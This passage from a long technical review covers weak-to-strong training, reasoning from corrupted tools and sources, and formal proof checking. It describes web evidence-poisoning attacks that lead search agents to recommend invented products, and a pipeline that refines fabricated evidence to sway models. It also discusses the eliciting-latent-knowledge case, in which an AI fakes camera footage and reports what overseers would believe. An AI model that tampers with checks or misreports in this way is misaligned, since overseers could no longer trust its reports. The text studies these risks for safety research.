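PGR rose with the size of both teacher and student on the language tasks, but in chess it fell as the student grew. Some students trained by much weaker teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training. These models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so training on the weak labels apparently made them lose some of the skill they already had.

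Teaching in small steps reduced this problem. The small model taught a slightly larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling.

The reward-modelling result matters most for a developer with a faulty checker, because a reward model is itself a checker. The developer could train a strong new checker on the old one's verdicts, but plain training of this kind closed only about a tenth of the gap. The extra training on the replies raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Burns and colleagues did not test whether a reward model made this way would withstand a reasoner optimising against it.

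The largest improvement came from a change to the training objective on the language tasks, which they call an auxiliary confidence loss. In plain training, the student's target is the teacher's probability that an answer is correct. The confidence loss replaces this with

target = (1 − w) × teacher's probability + w × student's own verdict

where the student's verdict is its own probability rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.70 and the student gives it 0.20. Plain training pulls the student up towards 0.70. With w at 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target is 0.175, so the student keeps its opinion and becomes slightly surer of it.

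This loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students. It adds no information about which answers are right, so it can help only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the teacher. It also uses a fact about the data that the labels don't provide. Burns and colleagues had balanced the two classes, so they set the rounding threshold to count half of each batch as positive.

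### Why the student can do better

A large pretrained model may already have most of the knowledge a task needs. On many of the language tasks Burns and colleagues checked, their largest models did about as well with five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as with full training on true labels. Such a model needs labels mainly to identify the task, and labels with many errors can still do that.

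Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out conditions under which a strong model avoids its weak teacher's errors. Their main example is sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

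A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student built on SentenceBERT, a model that represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, can correct some of the rule's mistakes. If the rule mislabels one review, the student has probably also trained on similar reviews with correct labels. Copying the mistake would mean getting those wrong too, so the student fits the labels better overall by ignoring it. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction. The student can also use similarity to label reviews that contain neither word, which they call coverage expansion.

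The proof assumes that the teacher is right more than half the time within each class. It also assumes that the student gives most examples the same answer as most of their neighbours, which in the experiment are paraphrases. Finally, it assumes that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, as measured by a number c. If c is 0.8 and a student is right on 90 percent of the correctly labelled examples, more than 72 percent of the wrongly labelled ones have a neighbour among those 90 percent.

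For a student that always agrees with itself on neighbours, and under some technical conditions, the bound for each class is

student's error ≤ disagreement with teacher + e × (1 − 1.5c)

where e is the teacher's error rate. Suppose the teacher is wrong 20 percent of the time and the student disagrees with it 18 percent of the time. If c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 11 percent, so it must have corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. If c is 0.3, the bound is 29 percent and guarantees no improvement.

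Both cases occurred in the film reviews, where the same kind of student, trained on labels from the same word rule, corrected the rule's errors on negative reviews and kept them on positive ones. Among the negative reviews that the rule labelled, the rule was wrong 11 percent of the time and the student at most 4 percent over five training runs. Among the positive ones, the rule was wrong 33 percent of the time and the student up to 35 percent. The measured c was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones, and the theory's bounds were 5 and 37 percent. On reviews the rule did not label, the student was wrong up to 16 percent of the time for negative reviews and 29 percent for positive ones, much better than guessing.

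Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, get a simpler result for tasks where the answer is a number. Measuring all differences by their average square, they prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

Suppose the right answer to every question is 10, and the student can only learn to give the same number every time. The teacher answers 12 to half the questions and 6 to the other half, so its average squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10. The student fits these labels best by always answering 9. Its average squared disagreement with the teacher is then 9, and its own squared error is 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement (10 − 9).

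The student dropped the part of the teacher's error that it could not express. It kept the rest, so its answers, like the teacher's, are 1 too low on average. If the teacher always answered 9, the student would learn the whole error, and the two would agree perfectly.

The theorem requires that the student can represent the true answers and that it finds the best fit to the teacher's labels. The set of functions the student can learn must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The set is convex when training adjusts only a final linear layer, a common way to adapt a pretrained model. Charikar and colleagues show that the result still holds, with some extra error terms, if the student can only approximate the true answers or has limited data. In their experiments on synthetic data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the student's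 gain over the teacher was close to its disagreement with the teacher. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the theory to classification, using the KL divergence to measure disagreement.

Disagreement alone doesn't show improvement, though. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the models so that the one with the better representation taught the other, the disagreement matched how much worse the student was than its teacher. The larger model isn't always better, either. With little pretraining data, their larger network learned a poorer representation than the smaller one, and its disagreement with the smaller one measured how much worse it performed.

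### Errors a student can copy

Both theories imply that a student avoids only those of its teacher's errors that it finds hard to reproduce. Suppose a student learns to identify leap years from 1,000 labelled examples, of which 200 are century years, such as 1900, that are not leap years. One teacher knows the full rule, but 20 percent of its labels are flipped at random. Another teacher treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year, so it gets those 200 wrong and the other 800 right. Both teachers label 80 percent of the examples correctly.

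| What the student learns | Agreement with the randomly flipped labels | Agreement with the divisible-by-4 teacher | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Divisible by 4 | 68% | 100% | 80% |

With random flips, the full rule fits the labels better, so a student that can represent it will probably learn it and reach a PGR of 1. With the other teacher, the wrong rule fits the labels perfectly. A student that learned the full rule in pretraining might apply it at first, but longer training on these labels pushes it toward the wrong rule.

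Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison on science questions. They gave the student a list of numerical features and the teacher only the first part of it, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce whatever the teacher did. When trained on the teacher's labels, the student did little better than the teacher. When they instead used true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student did much better than the labels.

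They also tried several rules for choosing which labels to make wrong in the language datasets, keeping overall accuracy the same. Some sets had errors on the longest questions, and others on the questions that were hardest for a well-trained strong model. PGR varied widely across these sets. The student quickly learned the errors on the longest questions, but with random errors it often kept improving throughout training.

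The most extreme test added the teacher's verdict to the question itself, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so copying the teacher took no skill. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

Students copied errors in the ordinary experiments too. A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only as often as the teacher was right. The students often agreed more than that, so they must have been repeating some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its teacher, the student's true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data.

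Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to human teachers. Burns and colleagues point out that their models had never been trained to imitate small language models, while future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and may predict human mistakes very well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also warn that the biases of people who evaluate AI can lead to systematic errors, which a student can learn.

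The large models may also have seen good human answers to similar questions in pretraining, which would make the right answers unusually easy to bring out. To address this, Burns and colleagues tested image models pretrained without labels. The teacher, an old network called AlexNet, classified 56.6 percent of images correctly. The stronger of two students reached 64.2 percent, against a ceiling of 74.9, for a PGR of about 0.42. So the effect doesn't depend on having seen labelled answers in pretraining, at least for recognising images.

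### Later methods and automated researchers

Later work has mostly looked for better ways to train the student. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the strong model already knows an answer when deciding how to improve the weak supervision. This addresses the main weakness of the confidence loss, which relies on the student's judgments whether or not they are well founded.

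*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when teacher and student were closer in size, as Burns and colleagues did in chess. A 7-billion-parameter model improved more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. But a teacher as large as its student is hardly weak, so this is partly evidence that better teachers help. The paper also claims that larger students make better use of weak labels. One of its comparisons is between a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. Since both models changed, the comparison can't separate the student's contribution from the teacher's.

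The largest reported gain came from AI agents doing the research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the teacher was Qwen 1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen 3-4B-Base, both small open models. Two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked for five more days, totaling 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

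According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the task, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and an evaluation server. But according to the article's headline, the results "vanished in production". A PGR of 0.97 for one pair of small models is therefore weak evidence that a developer could nearly eliminate the harm from weak labels in a different model.

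The agents' success also doesn't show that a strong model can do without a good checker. The agents were improving PGR, which is calculated from the true accuracy of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model. Measuring that accuracy requires reliable labels, even though the student never trained on them.

A later Anthropic report, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), treats this as a safety advantage. Its agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, look for ways to fix one alignment failure at a time. The report considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures whether a fix works. It contrasts this with tasks that are hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement could miss an automated researcher's errors. By the same reasoning, the approach is least safe on tasks without such a benchmark, which are the tasks weak-to-strong methods are meant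 for.

### Choosing a method without the right answers

A developer who has only weak labels still has to choose a training method and decide when to stop. Picking the student that best matches held-out teacher labels can favor one that copies the teacher's errors. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, a student that is always right matches 60 percent of those labels, while a perfect copy of the teacher matches all of them.

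Burns and colleagues measured how much true labels help in choosing when to stop training. On the language tasks, stopping at the point of highest true accuracy raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end, and by about 0.10 compared with stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels. In reward modelling, it added about 0.05. They call this "cheating" because a real overseer could not do it. The confidence loss made the stopping point matter less on the language tasks, but they had used true labels to develop that loss.

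They acknowledge that they checked results against the truth many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the methods were ready. The language results are therefore good evidence that a method chosen on some tasks can work on similar ones. This evidence is weaker for other kinds of tasks, because different methods helped in chess and in the language tasks.

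The theories don't remove the need for true labels either. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing among students by subtracting each one's disagreement with its teacher from that teacher's error. This method picked the best of eight students on one set of molecules, but it requires knowing the teacher's true error. Lang and colleagues had to know which labels were wrong to measure c on the film reviews.

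Even when a student has learned the right distinction, extracting it may require true labels. Burns and colleagues trained models on weak labels, then used true labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the models' internal activations. The classifier averaged 78 percent accuracy on a selection of language tasks, noticeably higher than the models' own answers. The same classifier reached 72 percent on models that had not been trained on the weak labels. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, but reading them still required correct examples.

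A developer may at least be able to mark the easy cases reliably. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Correct labels for easy cases can be enough for some tasks, but a developer would need some correct labels for hard cases to know which tasks those are.

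## Correct reasoning from corrupted premises

Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, and 1900 is divisible by 4, so 1900 was a leap year. This argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. But the first premise is false, and so is the conclusion. Someone who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong. A better reasoner makes fewer invalid steps, but that doesn't help here because every step is already valid.

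The students in the previous section could correct a weak teacher's mistakes because they had learned things in pretraining that did not depend on the teacher's labels. Similarly, how well a reasoner can recover from a false premise depends on what other information it has or can get.

### The limit on what reasoning can recover

Let T be the truth about some question, E the evidence the reasoner receives, K everything it already knows, and A its answer. The mutual information I(T; A) measures how much learning A reduces uncertainty about T. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. If the reasoner works out A from E and K alone, then

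I(T; A) ≤ I(T; E, K)

Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It holds however much computation the reasoner uses. Thinking can make information easier to use, but it can't add facts about the world that neither E nor K contained.

Accuracy has a similar limit. The best a reasoner can do in each situation is choose the answer that is most probable given its evidence and knowledge, so its long-run accuracy can't exceed the average probability of those answers.

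Suppose a room is safe with probability 0.6, and someone has tampered with its sensor so that it always reads "safe". The reading is the same whether or not the room is safe, so it contains no information. No reasoner can do better than answering "safe" every time, which is right 60 percent of the time.

A reasoner can easily be overconfident, though. If it believes the sensor is right 95 percent of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the room is safe as

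(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

The calculation is correct, but the reasoner is 97 percent confident in answers that are right 60 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation more carefully would not help, because the 95 percent figure is wrong.

Now there is a second, untampered sensor that is right 80 percent of the time, whatever the state of the room.

| Second sensor's reading | How often it occurs | Chance that the reading is right |
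|---|---|---|
| Safe | 56% | 86% |
| Unsafe | 44% | 73% |

Whichever reading the second sensor gives is more likely to be right than wrong, so the best policy is to follow it, which gives an accuracy of 80 percent. The second sensor removes about 0.27 of the original 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The whole gain comes from this new sensor, although the reasoner has to know which sensor to follow.

### What a better reasoner can still do

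A good reasoner will notice that the two sensors disagree 44 percent of the time. Each disagreement shows that one sensor is wrong, but not which one. If the reasoner trusts the first sensor more, it will keep answering "safe" and stay at 60 percent. To do better, it needs reliable information about the sensors, such as a record of what people found when they entered the room.

Prior knowledge helps in the same way. The 0.6 figure was itself uncorrupted knowledge about the room, and without it the reasoner would not know that "safe" was the better constant answer. The reasoner can also look for new evidence, but that evidence has to come from a source the tampering has not reached, since a second display connected to the same sensor would also show "safe".

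Finally, the reasoner can decline to answer. If it answers only when both sensors read "safe", it answers 56 percent of the time and is right in 86 percent of those cases. With the tampered sensor alone, abstaining doesn't improve accuracy, because every case looks the same to the reasoner.

### Corrupted tools and irrelevant facts

In mathematics, the problem usually determines the answer, so a false result from a tool need not lower the best achievable accuracy. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, tested whether models recover from such errors. They gave two Claude models 31 problems and tools for calculation and algebra. In some runs, hidden software replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong one.

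Both models answered every graded problem correctly when the tools worked. With one corrupted tool result, Haiku 4.5 got 21 of 29 right (72.4 percent) and the more capable Sonnet 5 got 22 of 27 right (81.5 percent). The 95 percent confidence intervals, 55 to 86 percent and 67 to 96 percent, overlap heavily, so the experiment does not show that the stronger model was more resistant to the corruption.

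In one problem, the corrupted solver returned only the root 8 for x² − 11x + 24 = 0. Haiku noted that a quadratic usually has two solutions, a fact the tool hadn't supplied, so it factorised the expression and found the missing root, 3. Substituting 8 into the equation would not have exposed the fault, since 8 is a root. Yin calls this a completeness blind spot, because substitution can confirm the proposed answers but can't show that none are missing.

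Models often had such knowledge but didn't use it. When the system always told them to review their work before submitting, both models reached 100 percent accuracy. When a separate checker was available but optional, their accuracy was between 79 and 85 percent. In the optional runs where the models did no checking of any kind, they got 12 of 31 answers right. These runs may exaggerate the value of checking, since the models chose when to check and may have done so mostly when the error was easy to spot.

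The perfect recovery probably would not carry over to harder work, because the problems were easy enough to solve without the tools. In 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory review, the model repeated the same tool call and received the right value. This worked because the software corrupted only one call per run, whereas a permanently faulty tool would have given the wrong value again.

Models can also go wrong when nothing they receive is false. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage that looked useful. The passage did not change the correct answers, but it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points.

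When Akimitsu asked for explanations, adding the passage lowered accuracy from 62.2 to 49.1 percent and the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 57.9 to 45.9 percent. But the share whose answer followed from their own reasoning barely changed, from 85.9 to 84.6 percent. A checker that tested only whether the conclusion followed from the explanation would therefore have missed most of the damage.

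Models that reason at length by default lost 11.4 points, and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning models were more accurate overall but not detectably better at ignoring the passage. The problem still contained everything needed to solve it, so this loss was a failure of reasoning that a better reasoner could in principle avoid.

### Fabricated pages on the web

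Questions about the world are different, because the right answer may not follow from anything the reasoner has been given. In March 2026 the makers of a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then recommended it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of this attack in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*.

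The agents answered shopping questions by searching a collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 added pages that promoted invented brands. In the simplest version, the added pages only asserted that a product was good. More elaborate versions placed the claim in an ordinary guide or review, or supported it with ratings, certificates and test reports. The main measure was how often an agent that had seen a fake brand then recommended it.

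Bi and colleagues tested two models with and without explicit reasoning, using both an ordinary prompt and one that warned about unreliable sources.

| Model and prompt | Recommended a fake brand, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3, ordinary | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Kimi-K3, warning | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, ordinary | 50.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, warning | 43.3% | 23.5% |

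Reasoning helped in all four comparisons. These models also recommended fake brands less often when they could search repeatedly and choose which pages to open than when they had to answer from a single batch of results. Searching further could give them useful evidence because most of the collection was genuine, and a search for independent support for an invented brand should find none.

Apparent agreement between sources made the false claims harder to reject. Suppose five reviews would each multiply the odds of a claim by four if they were independent. Together they would multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024. If one company wrote all five, the last four add no evidence, and if it would have written them whether or not the claim was true, the first adds none either. A reasoner that multiplies correctly but wrongly assumes independence will become very confident in a false claim.

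The agents often failed to make this distinction. Across ten models with the warning prompt, recommendations of fake brands rose from 28.6 percent for bare assertions to 38.6 percent for claims with apparent corroboration. In both cases, the agents obtained new evidence from a genuine source in roughly 17 percent of runs. They seem to have been less able or less willing to act on that evidence when the claim appeared corroborated, though agents accepted a claim and then checked it in very few runs.

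A model's general capability was a poor predictor of whether it would avoid recommending fake brands. With the warning prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol recommended them in 33 to 49 percent of runs, depending on the type of page, and Kimi-K3 did so in 11 to 24 percent.

### When reasoning makes false evidence more persuasive

In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reasoning. Their framework, MisBelief, has GPT-4.1 write a false claim based on a true news article. One copy of the model then invents supporting evidence, another looks for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrites the evidence to remove them. The model under test reads the claim and the evidence, then rates the claim's credibility from 1 to 5.

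Across seven model configurations, the refined evidence raised the average rating of false claims by 93.0 percent. This is a relative increase in a score whose minimum is 1, so it doesn't mean that the models accepted 93 percent more claims. The table shows the average ratings for the subtlest claims.

| Model | No evidence | Unrefined false evidence | False evidence after three rounds of refinement |
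|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning on | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo, reasoning off | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |

The claim that larger models are more susceptible is weak, and it rests mainly on the two Qwen2.5 models. After seeing the refined evidence, the 72-billion-parameter model gave higher ratings than the 32-billion-parameter one, but it had also started higher. Its rating rose by 1.29 points, compared with 1.79 for the smaller model. If susceptibility means how far the evidence moves a model's rating, the larger model was less susceptible.

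The reasoning result is stronger because it compares the same model, Qwen-turbo, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the model was slightly more sceptical when it saw no evidence or unrefined evidence, but it gave much higher ratings once refinement had removed the obvious conflicts. Wan and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that reasoning models give more weight to whether the supplied material fits together than to what they already know.

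The set-up also explains part of the conflict with Bi and colleagues. The shopping agents could reach genuine pages, while the models in MisBelief had only the fabricated evidence and their own knowledge. The refinement had removed whatever that knowledge was most likely to contradict, which left the models reasoning mostly from an internally consistent false story. Human experts also found 89.5 percent of the evidence credible, so a higher rating may have been a sensible response to evidence that looked good.

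This explanation is unproven because the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and measures. Repeating Bi and colleagues' test without the genuine pages, and again comparing the agents with reasoning on and off, could settle it.

Wan and colleagues tried adding a warning that described the evidence's likely purpose. With warnings written by GPT-4.1, the reasoning version of Qwen-turbo lowered its rating of the subtlest claims from 4.05 to 2.71, which was lower than the ratings from the other three models they tested this way. But all the claims were false, so a warning that made models distrust everything would also have looked successful. To be useful, the warnings would need to leave belief in true claims largely intact.

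A model's own knowledge can protect it from misleading context in medical questions. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions. The sentence either gave a fabricated clinical fact that supported a wrong answer or simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct.

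| Model | Chose the wrong answer after a fabricated fact | After a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

The more capable models resisted both kinds of sentence better, and their advantage was greater against fabricated facts. This may be because a knowledgeable model can contradict the content of a medical claim but can judge an assertion only by its source. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 points, while one attributed to the patient raised it by only 4.

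A reasoner can therefore be stronger in several ways, which have different effects on how it handles false evidence. Knowing more and being able to find genuine sources help it reject the evidence. When it lacks these, being better at building a coherent account from whatever it is given can make the evidence more convincing.

### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof checker tests whether each step follows, however persuasive the argument is, but it doesn't test whether the statement being proved matches the original problem. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, distinguish errors of derivation, where a step does not follow, from errors of interpretation, where the proof begins from a misreading of the problem. If someone reads "at most" as "at least", every later step can be correct and the proof will still answer the wrong problem.

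Researchers call a formal statement that doesn't express the intended claim misformalised. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a growing collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, separates three causes. In the leap-year task, they would look like this:

- The requirements state the full rule, but the person translating them into Lean leaves out the exception for century years.
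- The requirements say "leap year" without saying which calendar applies, and the translator chooses the wrong one.
- The requirements themselves say that every fourth year is a leap year, and the translator copies them faithfully.

All of these occur in practice, even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed theorems from 50 papers in a leading mathematics journal. AI models then audited the results and found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers, or 22 percent. In another seven papers, the theorem was false as written because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The researchers checked the findings and corrected the problems before releasing the dataset.

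These were difficult research theorems, so 22 percent is not a general error rate. The same paper reports that by 2 October 2026 the Formal Conjectures collection had 3,604 statements and 511 accepted corrections of misformalised ones, or about 14 per 100 statements. This isn't a precise error rate either, because one statement can need several corrections and unnoticed mistakes aren't counted.

A wrong statement can make a prover look weaker or stronger than it is. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a benchmark of competition problems and found 16 statements that no one could prove as written. An honest solver must fail these, just as it must fail programming tests that contradict their instructions. Other statements were easier than the original problems, for example because they covered only non-negative numbers instead of all real numbers. A model that proved the easier version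 still received full credit.

Even the reference translations used to grade other translations can be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) describes an exercise about a sum of the form 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. In the benchmark's reference version, the sum instead equals n/(n + 2). That is a different statement, so a faithful translation of the exercise would not match the reference.

Erdős Problem 728, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, shows how an AI can solve the wrong version of a problem. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early AI solution settled one version, but it wasn't clear that Erdős had intended that one. Participants in an online forum identified the intended version. On 5 January 2026 Barreto, who was prompting the models, asked GPT-5.2 Pro to extend its argument to that version, and AI systems went on to solve it.

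The problem here was ambiguous rather than simply mistranslated. A proof checker could not have resolved the ambiguity, since it would accept a valid proof of either version. The stronger reasoner could extend the argument only after people had established which question to answer.

A stronger prover can also help expose a bad statement. If it quickly proves a supposedly hard problem or finds a simple counterexample, the translation may be wrong. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures periodically run AI systems on the collection, and these runs either solve problems or lead to revisions. Attempts to formalise another Erdős problem, number 978, showed that the original question needed several extra conditions. In these cases someone compared the formal result with what the problem was supposed to mean. If the system accepts every completed proof without that comparison, a better prover will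 produce more proofs of wrong statements.

*AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, compares the formal statement with the original theorem as a separate task after the Lean code compiles. Its instructions require the model to match every clause of the original to part of the formal statement, then look for anything in the formal statement that is not in the original, such as an added assumption. This check requires a reliable copy of the original theorem and would not reveal an error in the theorem itself.

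Saldivar and Slivinski apply a similar idea to proofs in ordinary language. Their system rewrites an argument as a series of small changes and requires a stated reason for each, so an unstated assumption should appear as a change without a reason. They tested it on 95 proofs with planted errors. It caught 90.6 percent of the hidden assumptions, compared with 62.5 percent for language models that judged each proof as a whole. It had no advantage on arithmetic errors, which are equally visible in both formats. It also cannot reliably catch a misreading already present in the first line.

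### When the reasoner knows what the checker cannot see

So far, the reasoner has mostly been the one missing information, but it may instead know that the evidence is false when the checker does not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras. One part of the system predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions, and another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Keeping the diamond safe produces good footage, but so does letting a thief take it and feeding the cameras a false image. As in the searches described earlier, a more thorough search is more likely to find a plan that exploits the check.

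To predict the false image, the first part may need to represent that someone has tampered with the cameras. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, because it exists inside the model but doesn't appear in its output. They ask how to train the model to report it.

The obvious method is to ask the model whether the diamond is still there and reward answers that match people's judgements. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and fail to notice that in 10 of them someone has stolen the diamond and faked the footage. The table compares two ways the model could learn to answer.

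| How the model answers | Agreement with the labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| It reports whether the diamond is there | 990 | 1,000 |
| It predicts what a person watching the footage would believe | 1,000 | 990 |

Training favours predicting people's beliefs, just as the divisible-by-4 teacher in the previous section favoured the wrong leap-year rule. If the training cases contain no tampering, both ways of answering match every label, so we cannot tell from the labels which one the model has learned. Better-informed people could label some of the faked cases correctly, but the same problem would remain wherever the model detected tampering that they couldn't.

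The information limit applies here to the checker. In the room example, suppose the reasoner knows whether the room is safe, but the checker sees only the tampered sensor. An honest report would raise the checker's accuracy from 60 to 100 percent. If the reasoner instead reports what the checker would conclude from the sensor, it always reports "safe", and the accuracy stays at 60 percent. Giving the reasoner more knowledge about the room would not change this.

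The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training strategy its researchers had considered, they could describe a model that would answer simple questions clearly wrong despite having the knowledge to answer them correctly. They added that such situations might or might not arise in practice, so this was not evidence that ordinary training usually produces such a model.

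The center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, looks at why the model predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. In ordinary cases, the model predicts this because the diamond stays in the vault. If the same prediction arises for a different reason in a new case, the system can flag it for investigation, even if nobody knows what kind of tampering to look for. This method doesn't rely on the model's own answer, but it requires a trusted set of ordinary cases. If some of them involve faked footage, the method may treat tampering as normal. Unusual but harmless events could also set off false alarms.

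*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) turned the problem into a test for language models. Each example has several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector must tell whether the outcome really occurred or tampering produced the readings. Researchers can score the detector because they know the true outcome, unlike an overseer in the vault example.

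The paper recommends that later researchers also train a policy, a model that chooses actions, and measure its success more directly. That would be a harder test than fixed examples because a policy rewarded for good measurements could learn ways of tampering that the detector had never encountered.

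## Using strong models to check answers and repair the checker

When a model has become too capable for its checker, a developer can use the model to check answers or to help repair the checker. In the leap-year task, a model that can apply the century rule could find that the divisible-by-4 program fails on 1900 and reject it, even though the program passed all three tests. But if the same model wrote the program, whatever caused it to leave out the century rule may also cause it to miss the error.

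### Self-checking and checking across families

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared 37 open models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The models solved problems and judged answers without seeing the correct ones. They judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as other sizes of Qwen3), and those of models from other families.

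Lu and colleagues measure the benefit of checking as the verifier gain, which is the precision ceiling minus p, or 31.7 percentage points for the leap-year tests. This measure assumes unlimited attempts, so they also ran 144 pairs of models with a limit of ten attempts per problem. The verifier gain predicted the actual improvement well, and better at ten attempts than at three.

| | Own answers | Same family | Other families |
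|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier gain | Smallest | Slightly larger | Largest |
| False acceptances, as the checker gets better at solving problems | Rise | Rise | Fall slightly |
| Effect of reasoning training on the gain | Smaller | Smaller for Qwen3 | Larger |

Larger models consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but they often accepted more wrong ones. Reasoning training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to work through problems, made the Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

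One reason may be that these models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check mostly repeats what they have done. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm of self-checking, though. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong reasoner, whose errors are few and hard to catch. Its score on other families is an average that includes many weaker reasoners. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if models had no bias towards their own work. Lu and colleagues did find that, among models from different families, checkers accepted more wrong answers when the checker and the solver wrote similar solutions. But the two may write similar solutions because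 they are about equally strong.

Han cites a cleaner comparison by Tsui (2025) that varied only the errors' apparent source. On average, the 14 open models tested missed 64.5 percent of their own errors when checking themselves, but they caught the same errors when these appeared to come from outside.

The gains also depend on the type of task. Lu and colleagues measured larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on factual questions. A filled-in Sudoku grid is much easier to check than to produce, but to check a fact, a model needs the same knowledge it would need to answer the question.

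A stronger checker from another family can still add little. On mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, as checkers. GPT-4o had little advantage in three situations:

- On the easiest problems, both checkers recognised nearly all the correct answers.
- On the hardest problems, both did badly. Across all the checkers tested, accuracy on hard mathematics levelled off at about 65 percent, where guessing would give 50.
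- With strong reasoners, both missed most of the errors.

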